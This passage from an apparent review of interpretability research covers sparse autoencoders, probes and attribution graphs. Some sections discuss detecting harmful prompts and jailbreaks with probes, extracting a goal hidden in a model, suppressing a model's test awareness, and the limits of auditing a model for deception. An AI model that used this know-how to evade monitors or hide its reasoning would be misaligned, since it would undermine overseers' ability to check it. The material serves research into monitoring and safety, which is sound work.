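Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks did deviate from their account, for example because the direction a differed from neuron to neuron. They claim to understand only about half the networks they trained. They also warn that the zero for cosets may be too pessimistic, because they had to translate Stander's informal account into a program themselves. A poor guarantee is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, though a good one is strong evidence for it.

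Stander's interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but their favorable results did little to confirm it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results pointed the same way.

This exchange, which took about twenty months, resembles normal science more closely than anything in the work on language models. The teams used the same architecture and the same groups, and the later ones kept their predecessors' observations while correcting their conclusions. Theoretical work has since turned to how networks learn these structures. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) derives the order in which networks learn a group's frequencies during training, starting with the most important. The ghost-peak result described earlier also applies to groups in general, and it does not fit Wu's formula, in which the logit depends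 on g alone. Either the two analyses concern networks that train differently or one of them is incomplete.

### What makes one explanation better than another

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the latter of whom also worked on the ρ-set paper, try to define the kind of explanation the field is looking for. They say a mechanistic explanation describes the network itself and not only its outputs, refers to things that really exist inside the network, gives a causal chain of steps, and could turn out to be false. All three accounts of S₅ were attempts at such an explanation, and Stander's and Wu's teams showed that parts of the earlier ones were false or missing. The definition excludes other kinds of explanation but gives no way to rank those that meet it.

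Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, proposes a list of virtues for ranking explanations. It draws on several philosophies of science, including Kuhn's. Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as qualities that scientists value in a theory, and added that scientists who share the list can still weigh its items differently. The paper also draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. The coset account does badly by Deutsch's standard because, as Wu and colleagues pointed out, many different weights would satisfy it, including some that would make the network fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judged compact proofs promising because they reward several virtues at once. That judgment is reasonable, though Jaburi had helped to build one of these proofs.

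The S₅ dispute ended well because the rival accounts turned out to be compatible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests would pick out a single explanation. They trained very small networks on logical functions, listed every candidate explanation, and found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several readings of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, because the evidence cannot determine which explanation is correct. For example, a network could compute "exactly one of x and y is true" as "x or y, but not both" or as "x without y, or y without x", and the outputs would be the same in every case.

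Méloux and colleagues themselves reply that someone who wants to predict a network or change its behaviour may not need a unique explanation, only one that works. This is fair for many engineering purposes. It is less reassuring if the purpose is to learn whether a model is pursuing a goal it was not given, because two explanations that give the same results on every test so far may differ on that question.

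Causal abstraction is the most developed attempt to say how interventions might settle such cases. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can map the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. For example, suppose an algorithm for addition modulo 5 stores the sum in a variable s. If we copy the activations of the part that supposedly holds s from a run on 1 + 2 into a run on 3 + 4, the answer should change from 2 to 3. Stander's interventions drew on this work.

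The definition does not limit how complicated the map may be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved that with arbitrarily powerful maps, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm. They also demonstrated this on the IOI task, where their maps matched the algorithm on 100% of interventions in language models with random weights. Those models cannot do the task, so the maps were doing it for them.

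The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which assumes that networks store features as directions, the first claim of *Zoom In*. Sutter and colleagues accept that causal abstraction can be informative with such an assumption. But they object that the definition does not include one, and that once researchers drop linearity they have no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. The evidence from a clean intervention result is therefore only as strong as the assumption about how the network encodes features.

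Compact proofs penalize complex explanations, because a program that has to run an elaborate map on every input loses its advantage over checking the inputs directly. Wu and colleagues similarly noted that interventions do not measure how much an explanation compresses the network. So far, the size of the penalty is known only for networks small enough that checking every input takes about two seconds.

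## Sparse autoencoders: a shared method whose value came into dispute

From 2023, much of the field assumed that networks store features as directions and used one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to search for them. Researchers can train an SAE on almost any layer of a network without deciding beforehand what to look for, and several groups soon did. By 2025, some of the people who had worked hardest on SAEs doubted that the results justified the effort.

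### Five features in two dimensions

Researchers turned to SAEs because of polysemantic neurons, which Olah's team had already found in InceptionV1. Language models have them too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, requests to web servers and Korean text.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had shown how such neurons could arise. They trained tiny networks on artificial data to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers and then recover all five, with a ReLU at the end to filter out noise. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it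 stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon's five directions, d₁ to d₅, are spaced 72 degrees apart, with d₁ along the first axis. If a single feature is on at strength 1, the first coordinate of the activation is 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 or 0.31 for features 1 to 5 respectively. Someone who studied that coordinate alone, as if it were a neuron, would find that it responds to all five features. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. Suppose only feature 1 is on.

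1. The readings for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31.
2. A constant subtracts 0.31 from each, leaving 0.69, 0, −1.12, −1.12 and 0.
3. The ReLU turns the negative values into zero, and only feature 1 remains.

Suppose features 1 and 3 are on together. The activation is d₁ + d₃, which equals 0.62 d₂. The readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, so the last two steps leave only feature 2, although it was off. Errors like this are tolerable if features are rare, because rare features are seldom on together.

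Elhage and colleagues turned this into a definition. A representation is in superposition when WᵀW has no inverse, where W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. Different combinations of features can then produce exactly the same activation. They thought it very unclear how much of this carried over to real networks. They also struggled to define a feature. They settled provisionally on a property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

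Bricken's team tried to train networks without superposition by limiting how many neurons could be active at once, in the extreme case to one, but the neurons still had several meanings. They explained this with an example in which a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. The team decided to leave the model as it was and separate its features afterwards.

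### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE approximates a layer's activation vector x by a sum of dictionary entries:

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i, with f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)_i.

Each d_i is a dictionary entry, a direction of length 1 in the layer's activation space. The encoder, with its matrix W_e and constants b and b_e, calculates how strongly each entry is active, and f_i is the result. Since the dictionary is meant to undo superposition, it usually has several times more entries than the layer has neurons. Training minimises

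‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x).

The first term, the reconstruction loss, measures how much of the activation the SAE fails to reproduce. The second is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ leaves fewer entries active. Penalizing the number of active entries would be more direct, but small adjustments leave the count unchanged, so training could not use it to improve. The d_i need a fixed length because training could otherwise halve every f_i and double every d_i, lowering the penalty without making anything sparser.

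Researchers supply no labels during training. They name an entry afterwards from the texts that activate it, or ask a language model to propose a name.

As a side effect, the penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of active entries. If the activation is exactly one entry at strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE gives a strength of 0.9. Barez and colleagues call this shrinkage, and several later designs are meant to remove it.

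### From one layer to a production model

Bricken's team at Anthropic trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The SAEs' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries, and the team studied one with 4,096 entries most closely.

One of its entries responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The closest neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so studying single neurons would not have revealed the feature. When the team removed the entry's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic. A second transformer, trained from different random starting weights, yielded an entry whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. The entry often misses the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the",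 but a different Arabic entry fires there.

The team had picked such features because they were easy to analyse. To assess typical ones, team member Adam Jermyn scored samples from 162 dictionary entries and neurons without knowing which were which. The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not even guess what it represented, and the median sample from a dictionary entry scored 12. The team also had a language model explain each entry and neuron, then use the explanation to predict which words it made more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for dictionary entries and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

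These tests show whether the entries make sense, not how much of the layer they cover. The team estimated coverage by replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, which kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the layer provides, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary. They warned that a long tail of rare features could make each further percentage point harder to explain. They had also looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, but found none that satisfied them.

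Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Researchers then tested whether it worked on large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and found entries for the Golden Gate Bridge and for sycophantic praise. OpenAI researchers trained SAEs on GPT-4. Google DeepMind's interpretability team named its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

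### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

The number of features an SAE finds depends on how many entries its dictionary has. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The dictionary of 4,096 entries had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. One of the largest had over a hundred entries that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would contain an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries merge.

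Splitting can help, as when an entry for "bank" divides into one for investment banks and another for river banks. Barez and colleagues point out that it can also produce entries that do little more than detect a word. In either case, the number of features a model appears to have about a topic depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

Feature absorption is worse for anyone who wants to use an entry as a detector. In an example from the survey by Barez and colleagues, an SAE has one entry for words that start with S and another for the word "short", but the first doesn't fire on "short" as it should. Simplified arithmetic shows why. Suppose the activation for "short" is p + c, where p stands for starting with S, c stands for everything else about the word, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. Two entries, one for each direction, reproduce the activation at a penalty of 2λ. A single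 entry along (p + c)/√2 reproduces it equally well at a penalty of √2 λ ≈ 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "short" entry that includes the information about S, and the general entry doesn't fire. Someone who used the general entry to monitor a model for a dangerous topic could miss exactly the cases that have their own entries.

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random seed. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs with the same design and training data but different seeds often share fewer than half their features. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to recur, while rare ones vary a great deal. The correlation of 0.91 in Anthropic's comparison of two transformers does not contradict this, because that comparison concentrated on clear features.

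The pentagon suggests one reason for the instability. The activation d₁ + d₃ equals 0.62 d₂, so an SAE cannot determine from it whether the network stored two features or one. Using the single entry incurs a smaller penalty, 0.62λ rather than 2λ. Mathematicians can prove that the decomposition is unique when dictionary entries overlap very little, but Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. They recommend treating an SAE's features as one workable approximation, and reporting how stable the features are across seeds along with the reconstruction loss.

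SAEs might even find structure in networks that have learned nothing. Bricken's team tested this by shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix of its transformer and training an SAE on the result. Many features responded to single words, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team could not interpret them. But Heap, Lawson and colleagues later used an automated scoring method and found that features in random transformers were about as interpretable as those in trained ones (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, 2025).

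The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Information about the current word can survive random weights, so even an SAE trained on a random network may have an entry for the word "file", which is easy to explain and which an automated judge may rate highly. A list of interpretable entries is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned. The interventions on the Arabic entry are stronger evidence, because an SAE is trained only on the layer's activations, with no information about how they affect the model's output.

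### Comparisons with simple probes and prompting

If SAEs recover the concepts a model uses, they should make some practical task easier. Researchers reported early successes, using SAE features to remove bias from a classifier and to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) points out that each success rested on a single example, and that comparisons with simpler methods varied in rigor.

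That paper, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, tried to provide a fairer test by using SAEs to build probes. An ordinary linear probe learns one weight for every number in the activation:

P(concept present) = σ(w·x + c),

where σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A sparse SAE probe does the same with the strengths of a few dictionary entries:

P(concept present) = σ(Σ_{i in K} w_i f_i(x) + c),

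where K is the short list of entries that the probe may use. With fewer weights to learn and more meaningful inputs, the second probe ought to do better when examples are scarce or badly labelled.

Averaged over many datasets, SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes in every kind of difficult condition the team tried. They did better on some individual datasets, so the team tested whether SAEs contributed something different by letting a system choose among several probes. Adding SAE probes to the choice brought no consistent improvement.

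SAEs did seem good at exposing flaws in data. One entry predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as accurately as the dataset's own labels, because so many of the labels were wrong. But the team could find such flaws without an SAE, by running a linear probe over ordinary text and reading the passages it scored highest. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that SAEs had repeatedly looked promising until the team worked hard on a simpler alternative, and then the advantage disappeared. They added that they had really wanted SAEs to win, which makes it less likely that they neglected SAEs.

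Two benchmarks broadened the comparison. AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu and others published in 2025, tests whether a method can detect a concept and whether it can steer a model towards it. Probes beat SAEs at detection. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt beat every other method, including SAEs. SAEs did better than principal component analysis, a much older technique that finds the directions along which activations vary most. SAEBench, which Karvonen and others released in 2025, compares SAE designs on a range of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, its results vary by metric, and designs with better reconstruction at the same sparsity did not reliably do better on practical tasks. Researchers had spent much of the previous year improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity.

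### Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached the same worry through its own work on SAEs. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already help with something people cared about for other reasons. The team chose to test them on detecting harmful requests, particularly in prompts unlike those the detector had learned from. They expected SAEs to have an advantage here because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

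They worked with layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and used 4,046 training prompts. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals) and made some harmful requests innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and alterations that had not appeared in training.

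The score was the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE entry could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 SAE entries did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team predicted. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

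The SAEs also lost some of the relevant information. When the team trained ordinary probes on an SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the AUROC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones (0.039 after the chat training). An SAE can therefore preserve nearly everything a detector needs on familiar prompts and still discard information it needs on unfamiliar ones.

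Smith and colleagues offered several explanations. The SAE might have missed the right concepts or learned distorted versions of them. It might represent misleading patterns just as well as genuine ones, in which case using only a few entries would not protect against the misleading ones. Or "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so that even a perfect SAE would do worse. They came to doubt their original argument that SAEs should do better on this test, which weakens the result as evidence against SAEs and shows how hard it is to choose a fair test.

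The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs because an SAE had exposed a flaw in the data, and cleaning the data helped the ordinary probe too. Early on, one of the most useful SAE entries turned out to respond to question marks, which was useful because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team guessed that they could have found the flaw without an SAE, and Kantamneni's results support that guess.

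The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They said the probing result alone would not have persuaded them, but other groups had found negative results on probing, steering and making models forget information. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing successes should be easier to find. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs and doubted that related methods would transform it soon. But they kept SAEs in their toolkit and said that progress on the core problems could revive the work. Critics later cited the episode as a sign of crisis in Kuhn's sense, though Kuhn's normal scientists also test their instruments and publish the failures.

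### Finding what nobody was looking for

An ordinary probe has an advantage in all these tests, because someone has already named the concept and labelled examples of it. The best defence of SAEs is that they need neither, so they can suggest concepts nobody had thought to look for. The DeepMind team itself made this case in a later essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes SAEs as a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery. The essay recommends building a dataset instead once researchers know what they want to study.

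The discoveries it credits to SAEs include signs that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that they plan ahead without saying so. Researchers have also used SAEs to extract a goal that others had hidden in a model. But when Anthropic wanted to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, SAEs worked no better than a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts.

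Barez and colleagues make the same distinction between exploration and detection, and it fits the evidence. But the evidence for discovery is mostly a list of successes, without the strong baselines that overturned the claims about detection. Such baselines are harder to build for discovery because nobody can prepare labels for an unknown concept. Kantamneni's method of reading the passages that a probe scores highest doesn't solve this problem, since training a probe requires labels.

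Absorption and variation between seeds also make a failed search less informative than a successful one. Researchers can confirm a feature suggested by an SAE through other means, such as an intervention or a new dataset. But if the search finds nothing, the concept may be missing from this particular dictionary or hidden inside more specific entries. This is a serious limitation for safety, because an auditor who finds no entry for deception has learned little about whether the model deceives people.

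The DeepMind team blamed part of its slow progress on how it had measured success. It had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, and felt that in the first six months after "Towards Monosemanticity" it had learned little about whether SAEs made activations interpretable. Researchers shared a method and a metric before they agreed on what the metric meant, and nobody knew how much remaining error was acceptable or what reducing it would allow anyone to do.

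### Newer designs and present use

Most new designs change how an SAE decides which entries are active.

| Design | Rule for activating entries | Main gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | One set of weights decides whether an entry is on and another decides how strongly | Avoids shrinkage |
| JumpReLU | An entry is on only if its value exceeds a threshold that it learns | Best reported reconstruction at a given sparsity |
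| Top-k | Only the k largest values survive, commonly 32 to 150 | No sparsity penalty to tune |
| Batch top-k | The same limit applies to the average over a batch of inputs | More entries for complicated inputs, fewer for simple ones |

JumpReLU and top-k SAEs tend to have some entries that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens and have no obvious meaning. Smith and colleagues traced this to a penalty that depends only on the average rate at which entries fire. Two entries that fire on 1% and 19% of tokens receive the same total penalty as two that each fire on 10%. The team added a term that grows with the square of each entry's rate, which penalizes the uneven pair more because its squared rates add up to 0.0362, compared with 0.02 for the even pair. This removed most of the overactive entries with a small loss in reconstruction.

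They also warned that average interpretability scores can mislead. A dictionary could score very well on average because it has many easily explained entries for particular word pairs, even if a few opaque entries account for most of the activations. They suggested weighting each entry by how often it fires. They also singled out the Matryoshka SAE as promising. It trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones must also work alone, which discourages specific entries from firing in place of general ones, and it substantially reduced absorption.

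Other researchers have gone back to older methods. Barez and colleagues describe 2026 studies in which independent component analysis, which separates a mixture into statistically independent sources, performed about as well as SAEs, and a form of matrix factorisation was competitive on small tests. An earlier comparison favoured SAEs over independent component analysis, possibly because its implementation of the latter was poorly suited to neural networks. If the newer results hold at scale, the main practical advantage of SAEs may be speed, since the encoder computes the decomposition in one step.

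Another approach changes the model to fit the dictionary. In 2026 work that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers fine-tuned a language model together with its SAE and forced the dictionary directions to be perpendicular. Each activation then has only one possible decomposition, which removes the ambiguity in the pentagon. But as with weight-sparse models, the explanation applies to the altered model and not directly to the original.

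SAEs have also spread beyond language models, with some of the same faults. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, applied SAEs to a network that had learned a simple task by trial and error. Many features were interpretable, but a large number were dead, meaning they never activated. In language models, Barez and colleagues put the share of dead features at 10% to 50% when an SAE is poorly tuned. In Bricken's carefully tuned dictionary, it was about 4% (168 of 4,096).

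Researchers increasingly use relatives of the SAE that compare or connect different parts of a system. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers at once, or for two different models, so researchers can see which features the layers or models share. A transcoder deals with a basic limitation of the SAE, which describes the activations at one point in a network but not the computation that produced them. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output from a few active entries:

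z = σ(W_in x_in + b_in), x_out ≈ W_out z + b_out.

Here σ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, and the training loss has the same two terms as before. Each entry now links an input pattern to an output, so researchers can follow a chain of entries through successive layers, which an ordinary SAE does not allow.

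## Attribution graphs and the "biology" of a language model

A transcoder imitates a single MLP layer, so following a computation through a whole model requires one for every layer. Dunefsky and colleagues, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace circuits through MLP layers, which Wang's study of the indirect-object task had left unexplained. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic extended the approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it in a series of case studies. The team called the work biology because training, like evolution, is a simple process that produces intricate mechanisms nobody designed.

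### A stand-in for the MLP layers

Transcoders trained one layer at a time tend to repeat themselves. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they gave a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The Anthropic team therefore built a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

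a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ), ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k.

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the strengths of the features that read from it, and ŷ^ℓ approximates the output of that layer's MLP. With this design, the seven Copenhagen steps collapsed into features in the first layer.

If the transcoder were perfect, researchers could swap it in for all the MLPs and the model would behave as before. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on an 18-layer research model, using 10 million features. The altered model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They tested only tokens that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easy cases. But Barez and colleagues point out that the model was small and the test texts were short and resembled the transcoder's training data. Haiku was harder to imitate, with a reconstruction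 error of 21.7% even with 30 million features, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

To study a particular prompt, the team corrects the stand-in by adding an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's. The team also reuses the attention patterns and normalisation factors that the original model computed on that prompt. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, reproduces every activation and logit exactly. This match is no evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make up any difference however bad the features were.

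### From one prompt to a graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. Because attention and normalisation are fixed, the input to a feature t, before its threshold, is a plain sum over earlier nodes:

h_t = Σ_s a_s w_{s→t}.

The weight w_{s→t} adds up all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and the attention heads. Each term a_s w_{s→t} is an edge of the graph. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting the word "Austin" has a threshold of 1.5 and three inputs:

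1. Texas features have strength 2 and weight 1.2, and contribute 2.4.
2. Features for naming a capital have strength 1.5 and weight 0.6, and contribute 0.9.
3. An error term contributes 0.4.

The total is 3.7, so the feature is on. Texas contributes 2.4 of that, or 65%, and without it the total would be 1.3 and the feature would be off. About 11% comes from the error term, which has no inputs of its own, so that part can't be traced any further.

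A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the team rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to one, then multiplies the shares along each path. If Dallas features supply half the input to the Texas features, and those supply 65% of the input to "Austin", the path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.65, or about a third. The team adds up all the paths from a node to the output to get its influence, and deletes nodes and edges with little influence. By default this removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and researchers then group similar features by hand.

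Since the graph describes a stand-in, its edges are hypotheses about the real model. Lindsey and colleagues tested them by changing groups of features in Haiku, usually by setting a group to a negative multiple of its original strength. They labelled and grouped the features beforehand, which guards against choosing groups to fit the result. But they typically tried several layers and reported the one where the change had the largest effect. Some agreement between the graph and the experiments was also automatic, because the procedure prevents knock-on effects among features before the layer where the change ends. They therefore relied most on how the model's output changed.

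### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have found the state and then its capital, or memorised a link between the two cities. The graph contains the two-step route. Dallas features activate Texas features, the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals, and both groups promote "Austin".

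Suppressing the Dallas features in Haiku weakened the Texas features, left the "say a capital" features almost unchanged, and made the model answer with other states' capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the "say a capital" features and hardly affected the Texas features. When the team suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku's answers were no longer capitals.

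The team then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features that represented California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the suppression results, because damaging a model can change its answer in many ways, but few changes would produce the capital of the substituted state. Swapping in places that were not US states also worked, though it required a stronger intervention.

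Besides the two-step route, the graph had direct links from Dallas to "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that two-step reasoning and a shortcut work side by side. The swap does not measure how much each route contributes to the ordinary answer.

### Planning a rhyme

In the second case, the team gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Its second line ended with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began, and features for the sound of "it" had activated them. The team had instead expected Haiku to improvise, writing until the last word and then picking one that rhymed and made sense.

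Several interventions tested whether these early features mattered:

- The team suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and switched on a "green" feature taken from another poem, trying each position in the text in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.
- They suppressed "rabbit" and looked at the middle of the line. The word "like", which leads up to "a starving rabbit", gave way to wording that suited "habit".
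- They took 25 random poems, injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and let Haiku write the whole second line. It ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

In a poem about moonlight, injecting "green" changed a line about the peaceful night into "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Injecting the "rabbit" feature into a poem about rain produced a line ending in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

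Changing the early features changed both the line's ending and the words leading up to it, which is evidence against the view that these features are just a by-product prediction of the last word. "Planning" is a fair description if it means only that the model represents a later word and uses it in choosing earlier ones. The team found such features in only about half the poems it examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the rest, or Haiku may not always plan.

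### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, which they called existence proofs, and they warned that even in these cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate is rough and subjective, but few papers in the field report any success rate.

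Sometimes an attribution graph consists mostly of error terms. When the team asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the team could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder imitates the model worst on prompts like this, which are unlike ordinary text and are also the ones a safety team would most want to understand.

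Attention causes a different failure. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why. In an example of induction from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show how the induction head finds it. Elhage's team had explained that step in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues conceded that their method might count as a regression here. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to features on the correct option without explaining how the model identified that option as correct.

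The graphs can also be wrong about what they include. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They then made the same change in both the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences compounded over further layers, and larger transcoders did somewhat worse. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that searching for dangerous reasoning and finding none would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

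### The open-source release and what others found

Anthropic released the method as a software library, circuit-tracer, written by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of its fellowship programme. Decode Research added it to Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can make a graph without running a model themselves. The library's paper, *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote a separate library, and the company Goodfire built its own version.

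Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, now including researchers from Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, reviewed the early results. By then, users had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the Dallas prompt again gave both the route through Texas and the shortcut. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, Hanna and Aaron Mueller found features that mark the ends of clauses. The model uses them on fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may be what the suspect changed or the start of a new clause. Altering the features changed how the model continued. The review also supported Anthropic's choice of cross-layer transcoders, which generally beat single-layer ones in GPT-2 even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically.

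The review was less favourable on arithmetic. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is about 92, while another uses a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to work out that the last digit is 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a method like the clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues thought the two accounts were broadly compatible. The later review counted the difference as a limitation, because transcoders can "shatter" a smooth geometric structure into separate lookup features, and someone who had only the graph would not discover the helix.

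### Circuits that are too short

A more basic criticism concerns the cross-layer design itself. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) reports tests on a toy model of logical functions whose true circuit was known. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but rewrote a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step computations, which hid the intermediate steps.

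A simplified case shows why training rewards this. Suppose layer 1 computes A from the prompt, layer 2 computes B from A, and layer 3 computes C from B. A faithful transcoder has one active feature per layer, three in all. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature in layer 1 that writes A, B and C into the outputs of the three layers. The reconstruction is just as good, and the sparsity penalty, which roughly counts active features, is about a third as large. The graph then shows C coming straight from the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed this risk. In the Copenhagen example, ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through several layers, but the cross-layer version did not show this exchange.

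This bias works against finding chains like the one from Dallas through Texas to Austin, so the two-step result is still fairly secure, especially given the swap experiment. The shortcut is more doubtful because the bias would create direct links like it. But the shortcut also appeared in Gemma, where Anthropic's graphs used transcoders trained one layer at a time, so it is probably real. The evidence that the problem affects real language models is still preliminary. It consists of cases where the two kinds of transcoder imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour, without showing which kind is wrong.

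Cost has also held the method back. With biases ignored, Barez and colleagues give the number of parameters in a full cross-layer transcoder as

N = (e d²/2)(L² + 3L),

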